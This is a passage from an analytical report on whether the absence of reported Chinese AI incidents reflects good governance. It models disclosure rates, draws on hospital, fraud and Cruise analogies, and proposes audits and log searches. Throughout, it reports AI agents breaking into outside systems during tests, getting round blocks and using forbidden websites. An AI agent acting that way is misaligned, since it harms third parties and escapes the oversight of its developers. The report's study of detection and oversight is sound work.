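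Silence counts against a developer in this way only if the well-governed company publishes more than four times as large a share of its incidents as the badly governed one, which has four times as many. This condition is demanding but could be met, because the logs and monitors that prevent incidents also help staff find them. Anthropic found its three intrusions only because it had test records to search.

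Which row fits China depends on who decides what gets published. If each company decides for itself, there is some case for the third row. If officials or a general fear of embarrassment hold back every company alike, good and bad developers have the same low d, and the second row fits better. If company managers and officials both have a say, as Colville thinks, the answer is somewhere between the two rows.

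Exposure has the same effect on the ratio as d, because only their product matters. The United States has about 16 times China's computing power for AI. If exposure were proportional to computing power, with E = 1 for an American developer and E = 1/16 for a Chinese one, the absence of reported incidents would favour good governance by only 1.08 to 1, even with d = 0.8. Computing power is a crude stand-in for exposure, but the example shows that a year without reported incidents is weak evidence of good governance when exposure is low.

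With enough exposure, silence can be informative even if few incidents become public. With ten units of exposure and d = 0.1, silence favours good governance by 4.5 to 1, so a long silence from an industry running huge numbers of agents would be meaningful evidence. But this assumes that each incident has an independent chance of becoming public. If one authority can suppress them all, additional incidents don't make it more likely that the public will hear about one. Incidents also cluster, as Anthropic's did when it wrongly told its models they had no internet access, and clustering makes a quiet period less surprising for a badly governed developer.

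In practice an observer does not know d. Suppose it is equally likely to be 0.8 or 0.1, and the same for every developer. Averaging the first two rows gives a chance of silence of 0.81 under good governance and 0.51 under bad, a ratio of 1.6. But silence is also twice as probable if d is 0.1 as if d is 0.8, so it should make the observer think the lower value more likely. On these inputs, the absence of reports is better evidence that Chinese incidents rarely become public than that Chinese developers are well governed.

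The same model applies to the American disclosures, with the chance of at least one published incident equal to 1 − exp(−rEd). If d is 0.8 for every developer, a badly governed developer is 2.4 times as likely as a well-governed one to have a published incident. If d is 0.8 for well-governed developers and 0.1 for badly governed ones, the well-governed developer is 1.8 times as likely to have one. Defenders of the American labs are in effect assuming that publication depends on governance, while their critics assume that it does not. Hugging Face's public report came before OpenAI's, which supports the critics, but Anthropic's search of its own records supports the defenders.

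### Five explanations of the silence

There are five possible explanations for the lack of Chinese reports. Each implies a lower value for one of the quantities in the formula, and each makes a different prediction.

| Explanation | What it lowers | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Better control | r | The quiet lasts after Chinese models reach the level of the American ones that broke out |
| Lower capability | E | Chinese break-ins begin some months after the American ones |
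| Fewer risky tests | E | Few incidents in total but a normal number per test, rising as companies train more agents |
| Failure to detect | d | Old incidents surface late, through victims, outside researchers or searches of old logs |
| Concealment | d | Leaks and victims' accounts contradict what companies have said, and regulators know of more cases than the public |

One advantage of the capability explanation is that it includes a date. Its best-known proponent, Huawei's Eric Xu, has a commercial interest in faster AI development because his company sells AI chips. But he also called for a balance between advancing AI and managing its risks, The Straits Times reported.

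Most estimates put Chinese models four to eight months behind US ones. Anthropic's earliest known intrusion dates from April 2026, so equivalent Chinese incidents should start between August and December. Counting from OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face in July gives a range of November 2026 to March 2027. Lower capability can therefore easily explain a lack of reported Chinese incidents in summer 2026. It will be a weaker explanation if there are still no reports in spring 2027, provided that the models Chinese companies use internally are about as far behind as the ones they release.

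Lower capability is a good explanation for the lack of a Chinese attack as elaborate as the one on Hugging Face, but a poorer one for the lack of any break-in at all. Not every American break-in required the best hacking skills, and tests have already shown that Moonshot's Kimi K3 can attack poorly defended systems. Chinese agents also seem prone to attempting break-ins. The Straits Times reported that some of the warning signs in agents running on Chinese models came before the disclosed American incidents. Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University, commenting on those cases, said they were evidence that the ingredients for an uncontrolled escape "are present".

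Catherine Thorbecke, a columnist in The Korea Times, thinks Chinese agents will probably cause more serious trouble eventually. She notes that the Chinese industry has been putting significantly more resources into agents, which would increase its exposure to incidents even while its models lag. She also cites Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who argues that many Westerners underestimate China's progress in building AI that improves itself, partly because Chinese researchers describe the work in different terms. If Qian is right, outsiders may be underestimating both how capable Chinese AI is and how exposed the industry is to incidents.

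Fewer risky tests could also explain the lack of reported Chinese incidents. The best-known American break-ins happened during tests of hacking skill, which Chinese companies may run less often. A developer that never tests whether its model can hack avoids accidents during those tests, but it then releases the model without knowing whether it can hack. In that case, the lack of incidents would be a result of worse governance.

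The case of the Alibaba-linked ROME agent, which security systems stopped, gives some support to the view that Chinese AI is better controlled. But DeepSeek's agents got round a block, and nobody stopped Tencent's for ten days. Most of the binding Chinese rules also do not cover internal testing, so it is hard to see which state control would have prevented a break-in of the American kind.

Chinese incidents may go unreported because developers fail to detect them, and this possibility probably deserves more attention than it gets. People who distrust the lack of reports tend to suspect concealment, but that requires someone to know about an incident and everyone who knows to keep quiet, while an undetected incident goes unreported without any secrecy. Even Anthropic overlooked an intrusion for about three months, and there is no obvious reason why a Chinese company with less money would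 do better.

Chinese AI developers could still be concealing incidents, particularly since many have no whistleblower policy, as Colville notes. Nobody has produced a concrete example of one hiding a break-in, but this is only weak evidence against concealment, because successful concealment would also leave no known examples.

A similar puzzle arose in 2025 over chatbots and suicide. American families had sued over the deaths of young people, but no comparable wave of cases had appeared in China. Thorbecke wrote in Bloomberg Opinion that she had tried some of the techniques a 16-year-old American had reportedly used to get round ChatGPT's safeguards on DeepSeek, which kept urging her to call a hotline. The China Media Project had tested several popular Chinese chatbots and found them markedly more cautious in Chinese than in English. Thorbecke concluded that Chinese companies might be doing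 something right, but that it was just as likely that China's controlled media would never report such cases.

Her experiment was a reasonable approach because it tested the product directly and did not depend on anyone reporting a death. Its weakness, as she acknowledged, is that the teenager had used ChatGPT for months and might have gradually weakened its safeguards. The method is also harder to apply to break-ins, because outsiders can talk to DeepSeek's chatbot but cannot watch how the company supervises its own agents.

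### What Chinese officials reported about deaths and pollution

Nobody has measured d for AI, so the best substitute is evidence from fields where researchers could compare reports with what happened. Two studies cover Chinese officials who had reasons to hide bad news.

After years of worsening accidents in coal mines, chemical plants and other workplaces, China introduced a programme in 2004 that gave each province a set of "death ceilings" (American Economic Association, *Staying beneath the death ceiling*, 2017). Exceeding a ceiling would hurt the promotion prospects of the officials responsible. In *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government* (2017), Fisman and Wang found a sharp break in the distribution of reported deaths at the ceiling in every category of accidental death. This suggests manipulation, because honest counts should have produced totals slightly above a ceiling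 about as often as totals slightly below it.

Manipulation is the more plausible explanation for a sharp break. Officials close to a limit might have tried harder to prevent the last few deaths of the year, but accidents are hard to control that precisely. Fisman and Wang also found that accidental deaths fell more in provinces that gave city officials safety incentives as well, which they take as a sign that incentives at different levels of government reinforce each other. But a fall in reported deaths could reflect safer workplaces, better hiding or both, and the same problem applies to AI incidents.

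The study's one lesson for AI is that Chinese officials distort safety figures, even death counts, when their careers depend on the numbers. It does not show that they hide everything, because manipulation around a threshold may affect only the cases near it. AI differs in that there is no published ceiling for incidents, and company employees, rather than officials, would have to report them first. The parallel would be closer if Beijing began to judge provincial officials by the number of AI incidents in their province.

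The second study, *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022), measures the distortion. Chinese cities used to report their own air pollution, but in 2014 the central government began introducing automatic monitors. According to the American Economic Association, the researchers used news reports to find the exact dates of the change in 123 cities with 654 monitoring stations. They then compared the readings before and after each date. Installing a monitor does not make the air dirtier, so a sudden jump in the readings must come from the change in reporting.

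Reported levels of PM10, a measure of small airborne particles, rose by 35% at once and stayed higher, so the old figures had shown about 74% of the level the machines recorded. Residents noticed, and online searches rose by 200% for face masks and 28% for air filters.

The result has held up well. Garnache, Ghosh and Gibney (2024), in *Replication*, reproduced the calculations and found that the result held under different ways of accounting for the weather. They also checked an independent measure of particles in the air, which should not have jumped when the monitors arrived. It did not jump in the full sample. With alternative weather data, they found limited signs of a jump at some stations, but it was too small to matter.

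The 74% should not be used as a value of d, because an official can understate pollution a little every day, whereas a company either publishes a break-in or does not. The study is more useful as evidence that the central government had been getting bad information from its subordinates and paid for machines to correct it. A Chinese regulator may likewise know less about AI incidents than outsiders assume. The study also shows that Beijing sometimes wants accurate figures and lets the public see them even when they are unflattering, which counts against expecting concealment everywhere.

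### What hospitals and American companies leave out

Hospitals are a good place to test whether an organisation that reports more incidents is more dangerous or just more honest. *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* (Howell, Burns and colleagues, 2015) analysed nearly 5.9 million reports that English hospitals filed between 2003 and 2013. In 2011, the median hospital trust filed 5.87 reports per 100 admissions. For that year, the paper compared each trust's reporting rate with its death rate, adjusted for how ill its patients were.

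They found no relationship between reporting and mortality (a correlation of −0.01) or between reporting and patients' ratings of their care. The abstract mentions fewer legal claims at hospitals that reported more, but that relationship is not statistically significant in the paper's tables. Reporting did vary with how hospitals treated their staff. Hospitals that encouraged reporting, according to their employees, filed more reports (a correlation of 0.26), and hospitals that punished people involved in incidents filed fewer (−0.18). These correlations are weak, so culture explains only a small part of the differences in reporting.

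Howell and colleagues advise against using reporting rates to judge hospital safety. Their result could mean that safer hospitals have fewer incidents but report a larger share of them, so that the two effects cancel out, or that reporting is mostly noise. Either way, a regulator that ranked English hospitals by their number of reports would learn very little about their safety, even with thousands of reports from each, and the comparison of AI developers rests on only a handful of cases.

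Hospitals fail to report much of the harm their patients suffer. Howell and colleagues cite an earlier comparison with patients' case notes, which found that the English reporting system had picked up only 5% of the errors that harmed patients. In the US, hospitals often fail to record harm even in their own systems. The inspector general of the US health department reviewed the records of 770 Medicare patients discharged in October 2018, identified 299 who suffered harm, and later asked hospitals whether their systems had recorded these events. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that, of 266 events at 154 hospitals, the hospitals had not recorded 49%, and the inspector general could not tell for another 16%.

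Few of the missing records look like deliberate concealment. In 46% of the missed cases, staff did not consider the event to be harm, and in another 18%, recording it was not standard practice. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* attributes much of this to narrow definitions of harm. AI developers have the same problem. An engineer who sees an agent fetch answers from a forbidden website could record it as a security incident, record it as a training bug, or not record it.

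HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* found that hospitals had recorded 94 events and were required to report 15 of them to the authorities, but reported only five. They voluntarily reported seven of the other 79. If the 94 come from the same 266 events, as the percentages suggest, only 12 of 266, or about 4.5%, reached an outside body, and such reports are not necessarily published. The sample of 15 is small, but a legal duty to report evidently did not guarantee a report, even in a country with a free press and aggressive lawyers.

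Hospital events are frequent and mostly minor, and a busy nurse may skip a form that an AI company's security team would fill in. An AI agent breaking into another company is rare and dramatic, so the share of such break-ins that becomes known is probably higher than 4.5%, although nobody knows by how much.

Corporate fraud is closer in seriousness, and the evidence on it comes from the aftermath of the accounting scandal that destroyed the energy company Enron in late 2001. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, which had been auditing about a fifth of large listed American companies, also collapsed as a result. Its other clients suddenly had new auditors, suspicious investors and journalists going through their accounts. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, compared how often frauds that had begun before Enron's collapse came to light at these companies and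 at others.

Dyck and colleagues assume that Andersen's clients were no more fraudulent than other companies, which earlier accounting research supports. If so, normal scrutiny would have missed the extra frauds found among them. They estimate that only about a third of frauds are detected in normal times, with a 95% confidence interval from 24% to 45%. That estimate is an upper limit, because the extra scrutiny may not have uncovered every fraud.

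*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, an earlier paper by the same economists (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009), covered all the reported frauds at large American companies from 1996 to 2004. Detection depended more on employees, journalists and industry-specific regulators than on investors, auditors and the financial regulator. People were more likely to speak up if they had access to information or stood to gain money. American AI companies face more pressure from those three groups than Chinese ones do, so the finding supports a lower d in China. It also suggests that the American advantage depends on employees, some of whom now have reason to worry about losing their jobs.

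Fraud is a worse analogy in one way, since the people who commit it are trying to hide it, whereas most AI incidents begin as accidents. But a company can still decide to hide an accident, as the self-driving car company Cruise did in San Francisco. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (2024) describes how, on 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise vehicle, which ran her over and stopped. Its sensors did not detect her underneath, and it then dragged her more than 20 feet while trying to pull over.

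Federal rules required Cruise to report the crash. The next morning its employees described the accident to the regulator without mentioning the dragging. They tried to show a video of the accident, but the part with the dragging did not play because of technical difficulties. Cruise's written report that afternoon also omitted the dragging, as did another report ten days after the crash, although the company had by then given the regulator a copy of the video. Cruise later admitted to filing a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine.

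Cruise had a clear legal duty to report, a victim had been injured, and the regulator already knew about the crash, but the company still left out the worst part. An AI developer whose agent had read someone's database unnoticed would have far less reason to fear discovery. The case also shows American enforcement working, because prosecutors eventually charged the company. But it cannot show how often such omissions succeed, since the successful ones stay hidden.

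None of these fields supplies a value of d for Chinese AI developers, but they give a sense of what is normal. If d were a third, the highest value that Dyck and colleagues' estimate allows for American fraud, silence would favour good governance by 1.6 to 1 on the earlier inputs. If d were 5%, the figure for harmful errors in English hospitals, the ratio would be 1.08 to 1. It would reach 3.3 to 1 only if Chinese AI companies were much more open about their failures than American corporations are about fraud, which nobody on either side of the debate claims.

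If two-thirds of frauds at closely watched American companies stay hidden, the public list of American AI break-ins is probably incomplete too. Comparing the number of known cases in each country then can't show which had more, because the share that becomes public is unknown for both.

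## Observations that would decide between the views

Evidence better than a count of known break-ins has to come from records and decisions that companies do not choose whether to announce. Some of this evidence would take years of diplomacy to obtain, but a willing developer could produce some within a week.

If Chinese developers are better governed, those records should show their agents taking fewer unauthorised actions per thousand runs and their managers stepping in early. If American labs are better governed, the records should show their staff noticing problems sooner and holding back more releases because of them. If nationality matters little, companies in the same country should differ from each other more than the two countries' averages do.

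### A matched audit

In a matched audit, one outside team would ask American and Chinese developers the same questions and get the same access to their training logs and incident records. It would need several pairs of companies, because a difference within a single pair could reflect the two firms rather than their countries. Reasonable pairs would be OpenAI and Alibaba, which both release open and closed models; Meta and Tencent, which both run huge consumer platforms; and xAI and DeepSeek, which both disclose little. The team should publish its choice of pairs before it sees any records.

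Because Chinese models lag behind American ones, the team should make each comparison twice, once over the same calendar months and once against the agents the American company was running four to eight months earlier, which were about as capable. If the Chinese company's agents take fewer unauthorised actions in the same months but just as many at equal capability, the difference is probably due to their being weaker. If they still take fewer at equal capability, better control becomes the likelier explanation.

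For a random sample of agent runs that the team picks itself, it would ask:

- What could the agent reach, and did it do anything that nobody had authorised?
- How long did staff take to notice?
- Who decided what to do, and did anyone overrule a colleague who wanted to stop the run?
- Whom did the company tell, and when?

Incident records leave out the incidents that staff missed, but auditors could estimate how many there are by planting harmless fake incidents, such as an agent that contacts a forbidden address the auditors control, and counting how many the staff find. If staff find 15 out of 20, the estimated detection rate for such events is three-quarters, although with so few trials the true rate could be anywhere from about half to nine-tenths. The measured rate would replace one of the guesses used to calculate the publication probability.

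The other method comes from ecology, where researchers estimate animal populations by marking the animals they catch and counting how many they catch again. Two teams would search the same logs separately. If one finds 12 unauthorised actions, the other finds 10, and six appear on both lists, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. The teams have found 16 between them, so about four remain undiscovered. This estimate is too low if both teams tend to overlook the same kind of incident.

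A company could still edit its records before the auditors arrive. To make that harder, it could deposit a daily fingerprint of its logs with a third party. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file, and changing even one line of the file produces a different code. Auditors could then detect later edits, but not activity that the company never logged.

Finding an auditor whom both governments accept would be harder. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that in both countries the people who know how to test models lack authority, while the agencies with authority lack the expertise. CAISI has voluntary arrangements to evaluate models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and xAI, but it cannot block a release. China has many agencies with a stake in the subject, but none is clearly empowered to evaluate frontier risks. The US executive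 order of June 2026 also makes a public comparison harder, because the benchmark for deciding which models the government should review is classified.

The US and Chinese governments are unlikely to let each other's officials read their leading companies' training logs. A joint team from non-governmental groups, such as METR and Concordia AI, might be more acceptable, though both governments would probably have to approve it. METR already works inside Anthropic and has an agreement with OpenAI, but no Chinese developer is known to have given outsiders similar access.

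### Searching old logs

A developer can already search its own records, as Anthropic did in July. No Chinese developer is known to have published a similar review.

Anthropic's result of three incidents in 141,006 runs, or about one in 47,000, gives a rough idea of how large a Chinese search would have to be. If a Chinese developer had the same rate, a search of 10,000 runs would have an 81% chance of finding nothing, so a clean result would prove little. With 141,000 runs, that chance falls to 5%, and a clean result would be good evidence of a lower rate. These figures assume that incidents are independent, which Anthropic's were not, so it would be safer to search several different kinds of test.

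If Chinese companies have good control, a large search for past incidents should find almost nothing. If they have failed to look, it should find incidents that surprise their own staff. A company that has been hiding incidents would probably refuse to search, but a company with a clean record might also refuse because it sees no reason to invite questions.

A developer can also make a search look better than it is by deleting logs quickly, defining "unauthorised" narrowly or including many runs that never had internet access. The published result should state how many runs took place, how many had network access and how many the company still had logs for. Outsiders can search the public web-security records that exposed Tencent's agents, but those records cover only a fraction of what agents do online.

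### Whether a failed check ever delayed a release

A safety check constrains a company only if failing it has consequences, and the most visible consequence is a delayed release. The evidence for such a delay would be a dated record of the failure, the launch date planned before the failure, and the actual launch date.

OpenAI's delay of GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest American case, although the public has not seen the internal records. The Chinese delays of 2023 mostly concerned political content. Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3 is closer to the evidence needed, but the company is not known to have published a failed test that led to it.

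Individual cases are weak evidence because a company chooses which delays to talk about, and can blame safety when a model is simply late. It would be more useful to know how often models fail safety checks and how often those failures delay a release. An auditor could list every check for dangerous capabilities or loss of control over two years, then count how many the models failed and how often the developer released the model on schedule anyway. If a developer ran 40 checks, failed six and delayed the release in four of those cases, its checks clearly affect some release decisions. If it ran 40 and failed none, either its models are safe or its tests are easy, and the auditor would have to examine the tests to find out which. The count should include every attempt, since a company can retest a model until it passes.

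Defenders of the American labs would expect those labs to delay a larger share of the models that failed. Defenders of the Chinese system would expect the files of its regulator, the CAC, to show unpublicized delays. The CAC could publish totals without naming companies, and American plaintiffs could demand the labs' records in a lawsuit. Z.ai and MiniMax are listed in Hong Kong, where companies must promptly disclose price-sensitive information, so they might have to disclose a long delay to a flagship model. No count of these delays is known to exist for developers in either country.

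### Asking the staff

Researchers could send the same anonymous questionnaire to AI developers' staff in both countries, since employees often know whether anyone can stop a release. The questions should cover events more than attitudes. Asking whether an employee knows of a model that failed a safety check and was released unchanged is more useful than asking whether the employer takes safety seriously, which mostly measures loyalty.

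Many employees would not answer honestly if they thought their employer could identify them. Survey researchers can partly solve this by having each person privately toss a coin, answer "yes" if it lands heads, and tell the truth if it lands tails. No single "yes" then incriminates anyone. If 60% answer "yes", about 50 percentage points come from people whose coin landed heads. The other 10 points come from the half who told the truth, so the real share is about 20%. This method is less precise than asking directly, and with 200 respondents the 20% estimate would have a margin of error of about 14 points.

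A foreign organisation needs official permission to run a survey in China, and a company that learned of it could coach its staff. Researchers could start with former employees who live abroad, though people who left may be more critical than those who stayed. Staff at American labs also have reason to be careful after the dismissals at OpenAI. No matched survey is known to be under way.

Whistleblowers can provide documents, which a survey cannot, but their number depends heavily on the law. One draft AI law, by scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, would require companies to set up whistleblowing systems and would penalise retaliation with at least twelve months' wages. ChinaFile notes that it would protect people who report broad safety concerns, whereas the EU's AI Act protects those who report specific breaches of the Act. The draft has no legal force, but such drafts can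 influence legislation. China's 2021 law on personal information, for example, resembles an expert draft from 2019.

If China adopted this protection and several years passed without a serious complaint, that would support the view that its developers are well governed. Under the present law, the lack of complaints is little evidence of this. An authentic leak would be informative immediately and could favour either side. For instance, an internal report describing thorough tests for biological misuse would undermine the belief that Chinese developers rarely run them. A rival or an intelligence agency could forge such a document, so journalists would need to confirm it with several people.

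### The EU AI Act as a common yardstick

The EU's AI Act is the closest thing to a legal standard for developers in both countries, because it applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based. The Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The provider of such a model must test it, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents. Developers of open models are exempt from some of the Act's documentation duties unless the model poses a systemic risk.

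Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a company to withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A request for test results could show whether a developer that has published none had run any tests. If the company had tested its model for biological misuse before launch, it could send the Commission those results; otherwise it would have to run the tests late, argue about the law or leave the market.

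Companies can sign the voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act. The Commission's list of signatories, published in August 2025, included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta had refused to sign. None of the nine Chinese companies was on the list, though some may have signed since. The list is evidence in favour of the three leading American labs, but a signature is only a promise, and companies that don't sign must still obey the Act. Under the Commission's guidelines, non-signatories may receive more requests for information.

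It is unclear which Chinese or American developers, if any, have received such a request. The Act does not require the Commission to announce its requests, and officials must protect companies' confidential information. The public might therefore hear about a case only if it ended in a fine or a withdrawal.

Developers can also avoid the Act by keeping a model out of the EU. Tencent's licences for some Hunyuan models exclude the EU, and Meta has withheld some of its multimodal Llama models from users based there. The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. That exemption could cover some of the internal work during which the American break-ins happened, so even good enforcement might miss a similar incident.

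### The US–China incident channel

The American and Chinese governments set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI alongside the incident channel they agreed on in September 2026. They had already discussed the subject once that month, during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has described the channel as a way for either government to quickly tell the other about a serious incident involving its models. But as of 17 November, public statements did not define a serious incident, identify who would staff the channel or explain what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asked whether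 an incident would mean a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI or a market crash.

The definition also affects any comparison of developers. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reported that Bessent has spoken of "dangerous" Chinese models that people use in cyberattacks. If criminals' use of downloaded models were counted together with developers' loss of control over their own agents, the country that publishes more model weights would look worse at supervision.

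The White House said the next US-China AI dialogue would take place "by November", while the Chinese text used "in November", both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, separately from the dialogue. The two governments confirmed 27 November as the dialogue's date, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. In early December, it was still unconfirmed whether the dialogue had taken place.

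Even if it did, the public may learn little from it. The governments' short September texts do not mention publishing alerts. In Shenzhen the two presidents agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions that use AI. No written statement after the talks included the agreement, and Bessent revealed it in a television interview, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

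Alerts between governments could still give officials evidence that outsiders don't have. If a Chinese AI agent broke into a system without anyone abroad noticing, and China told the United States, that would be strong evidence that the agent's developer detects incidents and reports them to its government. An American alert would be similar evidence about a US lab. A lack of alerts, like public silence, would be much weaker evidence, and either side could send trivial alerts to look cooperative.

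Asia Society warns that support from leaders without capable agencies behind it "produces a channel, not a process". An earlier dialogue, which met in Geneva in May 2024, did not continue after the American government changed. Common tests would be more useful than a hotline for comparing developers, and the two countries may be able to agree on some. Bessent expected the November talks to cover best practices for testing advanced models before release. Gilad Abiri (2026), in the Caixin article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, argues that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. If the countries agreed on even a few tests and published the results by company, outsiders would have the matched figures they now lack.

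### The first Chinese model at Mythos level

A Chinese model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos would test Chinese governance without anyone having to negotiate access. Its developer and the state would have to decide who could use it, as Anthropic did in April 2026. Z.ai's co-founder Tang Jie predicted in June that China would have such a model by the end of the year, according to ChinaTalk. Kimi K3 was well behind the best American models in tests in the summer, and no known independent test has shown a Chinese model catching up since.

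ChinaTalk imagines three outcomes for a fictional Z.ai model called GLM 6. In the first, Z.ai publishes the weights within hours of launch, and security experts discover days later that the model can find unknown flaws as well as Mythos can. Beijing tolerates the release but requires later models to pass a test of their hacking skills. A real release like this would be strong evidence against the view that Chinese developers are better governed, because neither the company nor the regulator would have prevented an irreversible step.

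In the second, Z.ai recognises the danger during its own testing and brings the CAC a plan for staged access. Ministries and large state companies get the model first and use it to find weaknesses in their own systems, while China's Ministry of State Security looks for flaws to exploit abroad. Trusted technology companies and provincial governments get access two months later, and other Chinese companies wait several more months. The public gets a weakened open version.

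Staged access would show that the state and the developer can keep a dangerous model under control, but not that they use this control to protect people. How they handle flaws in foreign software would be more informative. The delay in wider access has made people safer if the software's makers start receiving reports of flaws and can fix them, but it has mainly given the state a means of attack if the flaws are exploited instead.

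In the third outcome, the model stays inside labs and ministries, and the public hears only rumours. This could be careful containment or a secret weapons programme, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether the country had built the model yet. This outcome would support the view that outsiders know too little to rank the two countries. Reuters reported in July that Chinese regulators were considering limits on overseas access to the most advanced models, which would fit either the second or the third outcome.

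The most informative detail would be who discovered the model's hacking skill, and when. A company that finds it before launch and keeps the weights private has a working check. But a developer could make a model look safer by testing it half-heartedly and reporting a low score. Outsiders could expose that quickly if the weights were public, but would struggle with access only to a restricted service. One release would also be evidence about only one company. If Z.ai held its model back and DeepSeek published an equally capable one a month later, the people who object to ranking by country would have the stronger argument.

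### How the observations rank

The ranking below is a judgement. Strength is how much a clear result should change a fair-minded observer's view, and feasibility is the likelihood that someone could obtain the evidence by the end of 2027.

| Rank | Observation | Strength | Feasibility | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Matched audit of several pairs, with planted incidents | Very high | Low | Outside evaluators at some US labs; no known Chinese counterpart |
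| 2 | Search of old agent logs, with the number of runs published | High | Medium; a developer can do it alone | Done by Anthropic; no known Chinese equivalent |
| 3 | Full count of failed checks and delayed releases | High | Low to medium | Individual cases only |
| 4 | Release of a Chinese model at Mythos level | Medium to high; low if kept secret | High | No confirmed case |
| 5 | EU requests for test results and incident reports | Medium to high if results become public | Medium | Enforcement powers in force; requests unclear |
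| 6 | Protected whistleblowing | Medium; high with authentic documents | Low in China, medium in the US | Partial protection in California; only a scholars' draft in China |
| 7 | Matched anonymous staff survey | Medium | Low in China, medium in the US | None known |
| 8 | Alerts through the US–China channel | Low for the public, higher for officials | Medium | Agreed, but details unsettled |
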